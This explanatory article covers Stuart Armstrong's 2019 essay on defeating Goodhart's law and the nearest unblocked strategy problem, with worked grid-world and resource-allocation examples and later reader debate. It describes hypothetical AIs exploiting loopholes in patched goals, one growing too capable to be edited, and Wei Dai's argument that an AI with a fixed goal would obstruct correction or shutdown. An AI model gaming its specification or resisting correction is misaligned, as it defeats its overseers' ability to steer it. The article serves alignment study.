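# Stuart Armstrong's "Defeating Goodhart and the closest unblocked strategy problem"

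## The 2019 proposal: treat a correction as evidence about what people value

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* is an essay that Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published on the online forum LessWrong in April 2019. It addresses two problems that can arise when people give an AI a flawed goal. The AI may pursue the goal so hard that the flaw dominates, and when people then forbid the bad behaviour, it may do nearly the same thing in a way the ban doesn't cover. Armstrong proposed that an AI should treat such a ban as information about what people value, and also allow for the ways people misjudge their own values.

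### Utility, proxies and patches

The vocabulary comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that does not know what an act will lead to can rank its acts by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility of act A = Σ (probability of outcome o, given A) × (utility of o)

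The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. An agent that chooses this way gives no weight to anything its utility function leaves out.

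That last property causes the trouble. Let U, the true utility, be the function that would score outcomes as people actually value them. Nobody can write U down, so designers give an AI some proxy V in its place. Goodhart's law predicts what happens next: a measure that tracks a goal stops tracking it when someone optimises the measure hard. The economist Charles Goodhart put forward the original version in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, offers a homelier case, in which IBM paid its programmers by the line of code and so gave them a reason to write long programs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four kinds of failure according to the cause:

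- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest proxy score also picks out lucky noise.
- Extremal: strong selection moves the world into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds the speeds a gauge can read correctly.
- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them.
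- Adversarial: another agent with different aims games the proxy, as in the story from colonial India of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The obvious response to a bad proxy is to patch it by adding a rule or penalty to the goal when designers notice or foresee a bad behaviour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a long series of patches to an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of −100 for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing one that isn't listed. They penalise the AI for forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and later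 to run an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers block each of these plans in turn, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates at extreme levels.

In each round, people dislike the attainable plan X that scores best on the proxy, so they add a penalty P that covers it. Once the AI can conceive of more plans, the new best plan is some X′ that resembles X and lies just outside P. X′ resembles X because whatever made X score well on the proxy usually makes similar plans score well too. X′ is the nearest unblocked strategy, which Armstrong's title calls the "closest" one.

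Arbital makes this prediction only for an AI that searches for plans by their consequences, in a domain too rich for people to list all the neighbours of a bad plan, and with no exact definition of what people want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because anyone can check every square. Good chess moves are hard to find, but chess fails the third condition because a program can have an exact definition of a win, so nobody needs an endless series of patches to specify which final positions are good.

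A reader commenting on an earlier post of Armstrong's, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, described a real case from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament whose rules required each side to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow these exchanges. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

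### Handing over the uncertainty along with the goal

Armstrong begins the 2019 essay by saying that an AI does "not exactly" have a Goodhart problem. The standard case involves a principal and an agent, such as a company's owners and its manager. Both know roughly what the owners want, a successful company, but success is hard to measure, so the owners reward the manager for the share price. The manager has other aims, and the measure serves as a check on them. With an AI, the true goal U is hard to define, and the AI has no separate aims for the proxy V to check, because V is what it pursues.

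Armstrong concluded from this that an AI's goal can be more complicated than a manager's. Owners have to give a manager a goal simple enough to verify, because a manager who knows more than they do would find more room to misbehave in a long, hedged description of everything they might mean by success. An AI that really does pursue V needs no such check, so its designers can make V as complicated as they like and include their doubts about their own description of the goal. This depends on the AI having V as its goal, which Armstrong assumes throughout. If training leaves a system with some other goal, the designers face the same problem as the owners.

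He wrote the idea as

V = W + Δ

where W is our best attempt to specify U, and Δ, the correction term, encodes how far W may be from U. People know that W oversimplifies, and Δ is where they record it.

Armstrong compared this to image recognition. A neural network learning to tell dogs from cats could in principle treat each training photo of a dog as a separate patch. It would then classify an image as a dog only if it looked almost identical to one of those photos, and classify everything else as a cat. In practice, networks do much better because they treat the photos as examples of a broader and vaguer category. Armstrong asked whether a network could learn "friendliness" from our failed attempts to define it, as it learns "dog" from pictures.

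Armstrong had tried a version of this idea in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In that post, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase and is given a patch against breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the patches accumulate until there is one against breaking black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggested giving the robot the whole list and having it work out what the patches have in common. He hoped that an AI with enough varied patches ("don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings") might infer rules quite far from any of them, such as not imprisoning small children. In a later comment he said that he no longer really agreed with the old post, but he did not say which part he disagreed with.

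Readers of that earlier post argued about whether a learner will generalise in the right direction. tristanm pointed out that networks trained by gradient descent tend to settle on simple functions, and a rule against breaking vases is simpler than a rule against breaking white vases. Another reader replied that a preference for simplicity helps only when the bad hypothesis is the more complicated one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the data may well be that reward comes from the button, and nobody wants the AI to act on that explanation.

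Arbital is even more pessimistic about examples. Humans need only one word for "poisonous", but the set of molecules it describes has an extremely complicated boundary, and "low-value" compresses far more than "poisonous" does. A set of plans that people have labelled as bad would be unlikely to cover every way a plan can be bad. The 2019 essay partly answers this, though Armstrong does not present it as an answer. In his main example, the AI only estimates how much of what people value is missing from their description, and never learns where the boundary is.

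### The grid world

In the example, a robot on a grid has to reach a square with a flag, and it loses 1 point for every turn it spends elsewhere. With no other term in its goal, it takes the shortest route and runs over a baby, so the designers add a penalty of −100 for running over babies. The robot then goes around the baby but crushes some vases, which people also value.

Armstrong then has the robot face six types of object whose value it does not know. Nobody labels all six by hand. People label some other objects, and the robot generalises from these that they typically care about one object in six, and care about it a tenth as much as about a baby, which makes the penalty −10. The best route under these beliefs takes nine turns and runs over two unknown objects, for an expected score of

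−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.33

The robot loses 10 points if it runs over an object that matters, and one point for each extra turn it takes to go round. If the object matters with probability p, the expected loss from running it over is 10p points, so the robot should go round whenever the detour takes fewer than 10p extra turns. That threshold is 1.67 turns when p is one in six and 3.33 when p is one in three.

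The robot that has only the baby patch behaves as though p were zero for everything except babies, so no detour round a vase is worth taking, however short. Any p above zero gives the robot some reason to go round things that nobody has mentioned to it. It then treats all six types with a little care, without needing to know which of them matters.

The robot maximises a probability-weighted sum of candidate utility functions, one of which assigns value to the first type of object, another to the second, and so on. This sum is a Bayesian mixture, which an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can pursue as a single goal. However, it makes the robot careful only to a limited degree. At a probability of one in six, the robot deliberately runs over two objects because it estimates that the time saved is worth the risk. If its estimate of that probability is too low, it will crush things that people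 would have wanted it to spare.

### Allowing for overconfidence

Armstrong thinks the estimate will probably be too low because people are overconfident about their own values. They can easily say afterwards that the robot shouldn't have crushed the vase, but they struggle to list everything they value beforehand, and knowing this doesn't fix the problem. He compares it to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take even when they try to allow for that tendency. The known remedy for the planning fallacy is the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the project and looking at how long similar projects took.

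An AI can take the outside view of its designers. Suppose that people, in hindsight, value one in three of the objects, but the designers first tell the robot one in twelve. After it crushes too many things, they raise the estimate to one in nine. Others point out that they keep underestimating, so they raise it to one in six and leave it there. The robot can consider the first estimate, the corrections, the attempt to correct for past corrections, and the continuing complaints that show the attempt fell short, so it raises its own estimate directly to one in three.

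The detour rule shows what this changes. Armstrong reports that at one in three the robot risks crushing only a single object, but he doesn't give a score for the new route. Suppose it takes two more turns than the old one. (Two is the smallest possible increase if the robot can't move diagonally and can move only one square at a time, because any two routes between the same points differ by an even number of turns.) The routes then compare as follows.

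| Share of objects that matter | Nine turns, two objects at risk | Eleven turns, one object at risk | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | −10.67 | −11.83 | nine turns |
| 1 in 9 | −11.22 | −12.11 | nine turns |
| 1 in 6 | −12.33 | −12.67 | nine turns |
| 1 in 3 | −15.67 | −14.33 | eleven turns |

The two routes tie when the estimate is one in five. All three human estimates are below that, so on these numbers the designers could revise their figure twice in the right direction without changing the robot's choice between the two routes. Only the robot's own correction raises the estimate enough to change that choice. With a still higher estimate, or a penalty above 10 for some objects, the robot would take the longest route and crush nothing.

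Armstrong stipulates the jump to one in three and gives no formula for it. The denominators happen to run 12, 9, 6, so the next term is 3, but the one after that is 0. A robot that just continued the series would have no reason to stop where it should, so it has to look at how often people object in hindsight. That evidence comes from objects the robot has already crushed and people have noticed, which is tolerable with vases. Arbital's happiness AI is a harder case, because by the time it makes its last mistake, no one can correct it.

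### The general procedure, and what Δ may leave out

Armstrong sums up the method in four steps:

1. Give the AI W, the current best guess at U.
2. Encode the known uncertainty about how well W matches U.
3. Have the AI infer from people's later behaviour how good that encoding was, and adjust it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for other types of uncertainty.

The grid world includes only one type of uncertainty, about the share of objects that matter. Real values would involve many more. People may also be wrong about the size of the penalty. They may be content as long as one object of each kind survives, which is an extreme case of the diminishing returns that Armstrong discusses in companion posts, or they may value some objects only in pairs. The AI needs a model that can represent such preferences even if nobody has ever stated them.

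People sometimes have no estimate of an uncertainty, which is worse than having a bad one. Armstrong's example is the idea that human value is fragile, meaning roughly that an AI which gets most of our values right and misses a few could still produce a terrible world. Before people articulated this fairly recent idea, it had not occurred to them to estimate how complex human values are. Several concepts Armstrong came up with himself, including "siren worlds" (worlds that look irresistible but are dreadful), should have brought W closer to U, but each one raised his estimate of how much remained to be done.

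To catch every such gap, the AI would need what he calls a maximal model, one that can include all human uncertainty and all human models. He doubted that one exists. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* he had concluded that no world could be terrible by our standards in a way nobody could ever describe to us. He thought it far more likely that there is some human uncertainty about U that no Δ could include.

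This admission fits poorly with the essay's closing sentence, which says that if we account for our uncertainty well, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Armstrong was more modest in the comments. When Wei Dai, a computer engineer and forum regular, asked what kind of mathematical object the encoded uncertainty was supposed to be, Armstrong called the last section aspirational and underdeveloped, and said his main point was that Goodhart can be defeated in certain circumstances. The grid world supports that weaker claim. Defending the stronger claim would require answering Arbital's older worry that a powerful search will find the places where the AI underestimates its uncertainty, and the objections Abram Demski raised in his reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

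John Maxwell, another commenter, wanted to build the idea out of existing machine-learning methods. He would drop the explicit W and give the system a dataset of examples of human preferences with soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.7 instead of a flat yes or no, to reflect people's doubts. The system would use active learning, asking about the examples whose labels would teach it most. In the grid world, if an object matters with probability 1/6 and takes two turns to avoid, a robot that cannot ask will run it over, for an expected loss of 1.67 turns. A robot that asks first makes the detour only if it learns that the object matters, which takes 2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33 turns on average, so the answer saves it 1.33 turns. Maxwell also proposed cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from its training, to find which ways of modelling preferences give reliable probabilities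 on new cases.

Armstrong agreed that these techniques could work. He worried most about distribution shift, when an AI meets situations unlike those its examples came from. People might specify a way of handling such shifts without including their uncertainty about it. Cross-validation gives little protection because the held-back examples normally come from the same collection as the rest. A robot could learn from a thousand living rooms that one object in three matters, pass every test on further living rooms, and then apply the same figure in a museum.

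## How diminishing returns make an optimiser spread its effort

An AI that maximises a Bayesian mixture of candidate utility functions can still put all its resources into the most likely one, even when the runner-up is almost as likely. This is the best plan if each candidate's value rises in direct proportion to the resources devoted to it. The AI has a reason to spread its resources when each further unit devoted to one candidate adds less value than the last. In the April 2019 essay, this point comes up only in a comment, where Armstrong told Wei Dai he felt that human values "have diminishing marginal utility to resources". He made the argument itself in posts from 2018, December 2019 and 2021.

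### How large a share each candidate gets

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not Armstrong's own, makes the effect precise. An AI divides a fixed budget among several things, exactly one of which people value. Candidate i has probability p_i of being that thing. If it is, spending x_i on it is worth

x_i^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η (eta) sets how fast returns diminish. At η = 0 returns are linear, and at η = 1/2 they follow the square root. At η = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm takes its place.

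The AI does best to put each unit of budget wherever it adds the most expected value. The next unit spent on candidate i adds p_i × x_i^(−η). When η is above zero, the split is optimal once this quantity is the same for every candidate, and solving for x_i gives

share of candidate i ∝ p_i^(1/η)

| Returns | η | Split at 50.1% / 49.9% | Split at 90% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
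| Square root | 1/2 | 50.2 / 49.8 | 98.8 / 1.2 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 50.1 / 49.9 | 90 / 10 |
| −1/x | 2 | 50.05 / 49.95 | 75 / 25 |
| Minimum | limit as η grows | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

With square-root returns, the 10% candidate gets 1.2% of the budget, which produces 11% of the value that the whole budget would have produced for that candidate. Because returns diminish, giving up this share reduces the likelier candidate's value by only 0.6%.

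In the last row, the score depends only on the worst-served value, so the AI can raise the score only by raising both, whatever the probabilities. A smooth minimum, such as the harmonic mean, is less strict. The harmonic mean of 1 and 9 is 1.8. Raising the 1 to 2 increases it to 3.27, while raising the 9 to 10 increases it only to 1.82.

All the curves between the first and last rows are infinitely steep at zero, so any candidate with nonzero probability gets some of the budget. Curves with a finite slope at zero don't guarantee this. For example, if returns follow log(1 + x) and the whole budget of 8 goes to the 90% candidate, the marginal return there falls to 0.9/9 = 0.1. The marginal return on the 10% candidate starts at 0.1, so moving any of the budget to it would gain nothing, and it gets no share.

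### A thousand things people might care about

Armstrong first worked through a case of this kind in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, dated 27 August 2018 on LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* index page. An agent can raise 1,005 variables that all start at zero. The agent knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable sets it to √x.

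Armstrong compared three versions of the goal V. The first is the mean of the five known variables, which makes the agent spend 200 on each and nothing on the rest. The second is the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter. The third is their expected minimum, which builds in the idea that human value is fragile. If all variables cost the same to raise, his set-up gives these values:

| Goal | Each of the 5 known variables | Each of the other 1,000 |
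|---|---|---|
| Mean of the known 5 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 that matter | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 that matter | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the second goal, the agent already spends two-thirds of its budget on variables that each have only a one-in-ten chance of mattering. The third goal protects everything equally, but the five things people definitely want fall to about a fourteenth of what the agent could have provided.

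To make the trade-offs harder, Armstrong made between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", so that they needed 40 times the investment to reach the same value. Under the expected mean, the agent leaves the stiff variables barely above zero. Under the expected minimum, he reports, it mostly neglects them while they are few, because there is a chance that none of them matters. Once there are about 40, at least one almost certainly matters, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

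Two of his figures don't fit that description. He says the expected mean falls from about 0.13 to 0.12 as stiff variables are added, but a mean over 105 variables falls from about 1.17 to 1.13. (Dividing by all 1,005 gives 0.122 and 0.118, which may explain the discrepancy.) And if stiff variables take 40 times the effort, the agent should never neglect them. When there is one, raising it to the level of the rest lowers the others by about 2% and removes a 10% chance that the minimum is zero. A switch near 40 does appear if the same effort produces a value 40 times lower, which means a stiff variable takes 1,600 times the effort to reach the same value. Neither error changes the order of the three goals from most reckless to most cautious.

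Armstrong and his readers noted that the model leaves a lot out. He gave the agent the list of 1,000 candidate variables and assumed that people would never want any of them lower. One reader thought that supplying the list was the fatal problem, because a real list would be too long to compute with. Another pointed out that the model omits cases where optimisation changes how the known variables relate to what people want, or where an action has perverse effects on them. Armstrong replied that an agent that expected such changes would optimise more conservatively, but he conceded that the model did not really deal with adversaries.

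In *All I know is Goodhart*, from October 2019, Armstrong reduced the agent's knowledge to a single fact. If an agent thinks its proxy is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount, the errors cancel and it maximises the proxy as if it were exact. But if it also knows that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than some default policy, it can rule out at least half of the possible errors. This would be the case for a nail factory that is scored on straight pieces of metal, takes over the world's metal supply and makes few nails. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so the agent stops maximising the proxy alone. A reader objected that the agent might just find a different policy that has a very high proxy score and isn't covered by the fact. Patches leave much the same gap. Armstrong answered, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

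### When an all-or-nothing policy is right

Armstrong (2019) instead defended the one-sided policy in *When Goodharting is optimal*. In his example, a robot stands between two squares. One candidate reward function gives it a point for every turn it spends in the left square, and the other does the same for the right. The robot assigns 50.1% probability to the left reward and 49.9% to the right, so it goes left and stays there forever.

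Armstrong argued that, in advance, committing to the likelier reward is the better policy for both rewards. Suppose someone cares only about the right square and does not yet know which reward the robot will find likelier. If the robot commits, this person has an even chance of getting a point every turn, an average of half a point per turn. If the robot moves back and forth between the squares to be fair, it loses turns in the middle, and each side averages less than half a point. The person has grounds to object only after learning that the robot found the left reward likelier.

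Armstrong concluded that people fear Goodhart's law because they know something about their values that the left-right example omits. He named four conditions under which he thought they need not fear it unduly:

- The AI maximises a Bayesian mixture, not just the likeliest candidate. The two coincide for the left-right robot because it can earn only one reward at a time, but they usually differ.
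- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the AI doesn't mark it down for being complicated. Armstrong thought this the hardest condition to meet.
- The candidates are on comparable scales. Otherwise a candidate with a 1% probability and rewards 100 times as large counts as much as a certain one, and effort flows to whatever is easiest to push up.
- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the learning process includes that fact.

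For the last condition, he changed the rewards so that after n turns on a square, the robot earns 1/(log n + 1) for its next turn there. He also discounted later turns, which is equivalent to a fixed chance each turn that the experiment ends. The robot now visits both squares infinitely often, as long as each reward has some probability, however small. The reward for staying on one square shrinks towards zero, so moving to the other eventually becomes worthwhile.

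"Sooner or later" can be a very long time, though. With natural logarithms and odds of 90 to 10, the robot spends about 3,000 turns on the left before another turn there is worth less than a first turn on the right, even if crossing takes no time. At 99 to 1, it spends more than 10^42 turns there. If each turn carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the experiment, the robot at 90 to 10 has only about a 5% chance of reaching the right square. Armstrong chose returns that diminish very weakly to show how little it takes to change the optimal policy. But returns that diminish this weakly would protect an unlikely value only in principle.

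How fast returns diminish therefore matters a great deal, and one reader doubted that an AI could infer the rate. The reader argued that a wrong rate would bring back a milder form of the same problem, and that averaging over possible rates might not help, because the slowest-diminishing candidates would dominate the average. Armstrong replied in one line that the AI should renormalise the candidates to prevent this. Suppose two equally likely goods share a budget of 10,000, and one has square-root returns while the other has linear returns. Without renormalising, an AI that maximises the average spends 0.25 on the first good and the rest on the second. If it rescales each good's value so that the maximum achievable is 1, it spends 2,500 on the first. That is a large improvement, but the AI still doesn't know which curve is right, and Armstrong himself said that every standard method of normalising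 introduces its own distortions.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out, and Armstrong agreed, that the post also assumes the AI cannot learn anything more about the true reward. If it can, committing to the most likely or average reward is almost always worse than learning more first.

An AI can sometimes serve several candidate rewards at once, so errors in the probabilities do less harm. Armstrong added two squares to the robot's world. One gives 0.7 points on the left reward and 0.5 on the right, and the other gives the reverse. The robot now settles on the first, where it expects 0.60 points per turn instead of 0.501 and also earns points on the right reward. If he instead adds a square that gives 1.5 on the left reward and −0.1 on the right, the robot goes there, and the right reward, which is less likely, ends up lower than if the robot had done nothing.

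Armstrong first described this second case as negative-sum, but corrected the post after a reader noticed that its rewards add up to more than those of the first (1.4 against 1.2). Whether the robot compromises depends on the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that cannot improve one reward without reducing another. On a rounded boundary, a compromise achieves most of the maximum for both rewards, while on a flat one, a small change in the odds can move the robot from one extreme to the other. Diminishing returns make the boundary rounder. An even split of the budget achieves 50% of each reward's maximum when returns are linear, and 71% when they grow with the square root of spending.

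### Bayesian mixtures against minimums

Some people would go further and have an AI judge each plan by the lowest score any candidate utility function gives it. Armstrong compared this kind of conservatism with Bayesian mixtures in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (July 2021). He sorted variables into three classes. Valuable variables (a) add to the total linearly. Necessary variables (b) ruin the total if they fail, as when no conscious minds exist. Disaster variables (c), such as suffering, do enormous damage if they go far below zero. Each class has N members, of which n matter, and the AI doesn't know which.

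Let σ be one possible selection of the variables that matter, with σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ as its valuable, necessary and disaster members. The candidate utility for that selection is

u_σ = (Σ a over σ₁) × (Π H(b) over σ₂) − (Σ e^(−c) over σ₃)

where H(b) is 1 if b is above zero and 0 otherwise. (The published formula runs the product over σ₃, a slip that a reader caught.) The Bayesian mixture is the average of u_σ over all possible selections. In that average, each valuable variable counts for n₁/N₁ of its size. Each disaster variable subtracts e^(−c) × n₃/N₃. If one necessary variable fails, the valuable part shrinks by a factor of 1 − n₂/N₂, which the post misprints in one place as 1 − n₃/N₃.

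If 5 of 20 possibly necessary variables matter, letting one fail reduces the expected value of the valuable part by a quarter. An optimiser maximising the mixture will therefore let one fail if that raises the valuable variables by more than a third. Armstrong considers this flexibility a merit. But he made the valuable variables linear, so a large enough increase in them always justifies the risk, even if the variable at stake is the existence of conscious minds. Diminishing returns would help here too. If the valuable variables could add at most another tenth to the total, no increase in them would justify a 25% chance of losing everything.

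Errors in the counts n₁, n₂ or n₃ rescale parts of the mixture's total but usually do little harm. Putting a variable in the wrong class, however, can be catastrophic, because an AI that treats a necessary variable as merely valuable may sacrifice it. The classes also partly address the 2018 complaint that variables could only go up. If people want v to stay between two limits, designers can enter its distance above the lower limit and its distance below the upper limit as disaster variables.

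None of this helps with a variable that nobody has listed, and Armstrong accepted that Goodhart's problem always remains in that case. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that makes this precise. If raising any feature of the world takes resources, maximising a proxy drives each feature it omits to its lowest possible value. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. Returns do diminish, since each further unit of happiness takes more resources than the one before, but the agent has no reason to switch to beauty because its goal gives beauty no weight.

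Armstrong argues against taking the minimum across candidates because doing so ignores their probabilities. Suppose there are 10^24 possibly necessary variables and only one of them matters. The failure of any one counts as a loss of one part in 10^24 under the mixture, but as a total loss under the minimum. If one has already failed, an optimiser maximising the minimum would give up nearly all the valuable variables for an infinitesimal chance of restoring it.

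The 2018 model also used a minimum, but put it inside the utility function, where it expressed a belief that people need some of everything they care about. The agent still averaged over its uncertainty about what people care about. A minimum across candidate utility functions is a decision rule, which the agent applies whatever it believes. Suppose it is 99% sure that people value only friendship and 1% sure that they value only fun, with linear returns. A minimum across the two hypotheses makes it split its budget evenly, which almost certainly wastes half. If people really want whichever of the two they have less of, the even split is correct, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser will choose it. A comment under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests a less rigid form of the belief, in which the best utility function would be a smooth minimum of some of the features, and the best approximation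 under uncertainty would be a smooth minimum of all of them with different weights.

Armstrong thinks any good argument for the decision rule can become part of the mixture. If someone warns that the mixture risks some problem, the designers can decide how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then put the answer into the utility function. He calls this argument "not fully proven" and allows that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are too clever for their own good when they try to write down all their preferences. The case for maximising depends on how good the AI's beliefs are. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, started from this point in *AISC team report* (2023) and asked what an agent would have to know about the utility function for it to be wrong to maximise that function's expected value.

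A reader of the 2021 post suggested a case where good beliefs are hard to form. A driver must choose a route between two places, and an opponent has buried a limited number of landmines along the routes. If the driver can predict even roughly where the mines are, ordinary expected utility is enough. But with two roads and one mine, a driver who always takes the road that looks safer gives a clever opponent a reason to mine it. The driver does better to choose at random, which guards against the worst placement the opponent could pick. The reader thought this closely resembled maximising the minimum.

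## From uncertainty to fuzziness: the link to the preference-synthesis agenda

In his comments under Armstrong's 2019 essay, Wei Dai first asked about the details of the four-step procedure. He asked whether W was a single utility function, and whether the encoded uncertainty was a probability distribution over U, over the gap between U and W, or something else.

Wei Dai then gave a case in which the AI seems unable to correct its designers. Suppose that a certain kind of computation is very bad, as a detailed simulation of someone suffering might be. The designers' W gives it a value of 0 and they record no doubt about this, so the AI is certain that it does no harm. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the AI no way to change its mind:

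P(bad | evidence) = P(evidence | bad) × P(bad) / P(evidence)

If P(bad) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever people say afterwards. A starting value of one in a million would be enough. If people are ten times as likely to complain about a bad computation as about a harmless one, six independent complaints bring the odds to about even, and a seventh makes them about ten to one that the computation is bad.

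The grid world suggests a partial solution, since the robot there corrects its designers' estimate for overconfidence. An AI could correct a zero the same way, but only if it had its own prior, separate from its designers', in which the computation might be bad. Wei Dai asked whether Armstrong had such a prior in mind, and Armstrong's reply left the question open.

Wei Dai also asked about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Jessica Taylor's *A first look at the hard problem of corrigibility* had considered several ways for an AI to represent people's uncertainty about their own utility functions, and had concluded that none would solve the problem. Armstrong took the worry to be that the uncertainty eventually runs out. An AI may defer to people while they can still teach it something about U, but it loses that reason to defer once it has learned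 everything.

Armstrong answered that he was trying to design something closer to a low-impact agent, one built to avoid large effects on the world, than to a corrigible agent. He wanted the AI to avoid maximising a narrow V, to keep a decent U among its candidates and not to "behave too badly". He didn't expect it to work out the best possible U.

He also rejected an assumption he saw in Taylor's analysis, that people have a definite utility function which an AI could learn by watching them. In his picture, the AI draws boundaries that people don't and can't know, as image-recognition networks draw a boundary between dogs and cats. He suggested that "fuzziness" might be a better word than "uncertainty", because what he meant would remain even for someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains.

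### Accepting a known loss

Wei Dai asked whether the fuzziness would ever go away. If it didn't, a powerful AI might spend vast resources on values that people could have had but don't, which would be an enormous waste by their real values. People could plan to shut the AI down before it used up too much, but then they would need a solution to corrigibility, and the AI's safety would depend mostly on that solution. Without one, Wei Dai argued, the AI would obstruct people who tried to clarify their own values, because their clarified values would differ from its goal and they would then want to shut it down or change the goal.

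Armstrong replied that the fuzziness would never fully resolve. He was also working on ways to synthesise people's actual values, and he thought researchers should pursue both approaches and later use whichever looked more promising. If some fuzziness remained after synthesis had gone as far as it could, people could "accept the known loss to avoid the likely failure" of maximising their best candidate without the fuzziness. He expected diminishing returns to make this loss easier to accept. Even without them, he thought the loss could be worth accepting if maximising the wrong goal was likely enough to end badly.

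Whether an AI should split its resources among possible values or put everything into one depends heavily on the numbers. As a rough example, suppose there are ten possible values, only one of which people hold. An AI that splits its resources evenly gives people 10% of the achievable value if returns are linear, and 32% if they follow a square root. An AI that puts everything into one candidate gives them 100% if it guesses right and nothing if it guesses wrong. The even split therefore has the higher expected value if the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 90% in the linear case, or 68% in the square-root case. If a wrong guess produces a world as bad as the best one is good, these thresholds fall to 45% and 34%.

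Armstrong's reply dealt with the waste but not the obstruction, which diminishing returns don't prevent. No matter how little a compromise wastes, an AI that maximises it does worse by its own measure if people replace the goal, so it still has a reason to obstruct them.

### One hundred simulated reflections

Armstrong developed the idea of fuzziness in a follow-up post that spring. He imagined a person, H, who has never thought about population ethics, the question of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. An AI runs 100 reasonable simulations in which H learns about the subject, varying the presentation slightly each time. In 45 runs H endorses total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. In 15 H prefers average utilitarianism, which divides the total by the number of people, and in the other 40 H settles on some compromise.

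The AI now knows everything about the opinions H might reach, but it doesn't know which is H's "actual" opinion, because that depends on how the designers define it. The sharpest choice is to round the result to total utilitarianism. They could also put the three views on a common scale and add them with weights of 45, 15 and 40. The fuzzier choices are to weight the three views equally, or to keep the 45-15-40 weights but combine the views with a smooth minimum.

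These choices can lead to very different worlds. The scores below are invented, and the smooth minimum is the harmonic mean. World A has a huge population with lives barely worth living, world C has a much smaller and happier one, and world B lies in between.

| | World A | World B | World C | Best world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the total view | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| Score on the average view | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | C |
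| Score on the compromise view | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | B |
| Rounded to the total view | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| Sum weighted 45-15-40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.70 | B |
| Equal weights | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.70 | C |
| Harmonic mean weighted 45-15-40 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.68 | C |

More simulations of H would not settle which row to use. An AI choosing a plan treats a 45-15-40 mix the same way whether the weights express ignorance or a decision about how to define H's values. The distinction matters when the AI can ask questions, because an uncertain AI may gain by asking, as in John Maxwell's active-learning proposal, while an AI with a fuzzy goal gains nothing from an answer that cannot change its weights. Because answers cannot change the weights, Armstrong avoids Taylor's problem of uncertainty running out, but Wei Dai's worry about shutdown remains for the same reason.

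If H has no settled view, resources spent on a compromise aren't wasted on values that H lacks. But Armstrong also allowed designers to add fuzziness to cover an uncertainty that would be too dangerous for the AI to resolve, or to guard against Goodhart problems even if they don't believe the fuzziness is real. In those cases, some of the resources may well go to things nobody wants.

Population ethics is a tidy example because it starts from three well-defined theories. Armstrong pointed out that people normally start with much less, such as examples of good and bad behaviour in a narrow range of circumstances. Someone has to decide how the AI should extend these to new cases. He called such decisions "extrapolation choices" and used "extrapolation desiderata" for the properties people would want them to have.

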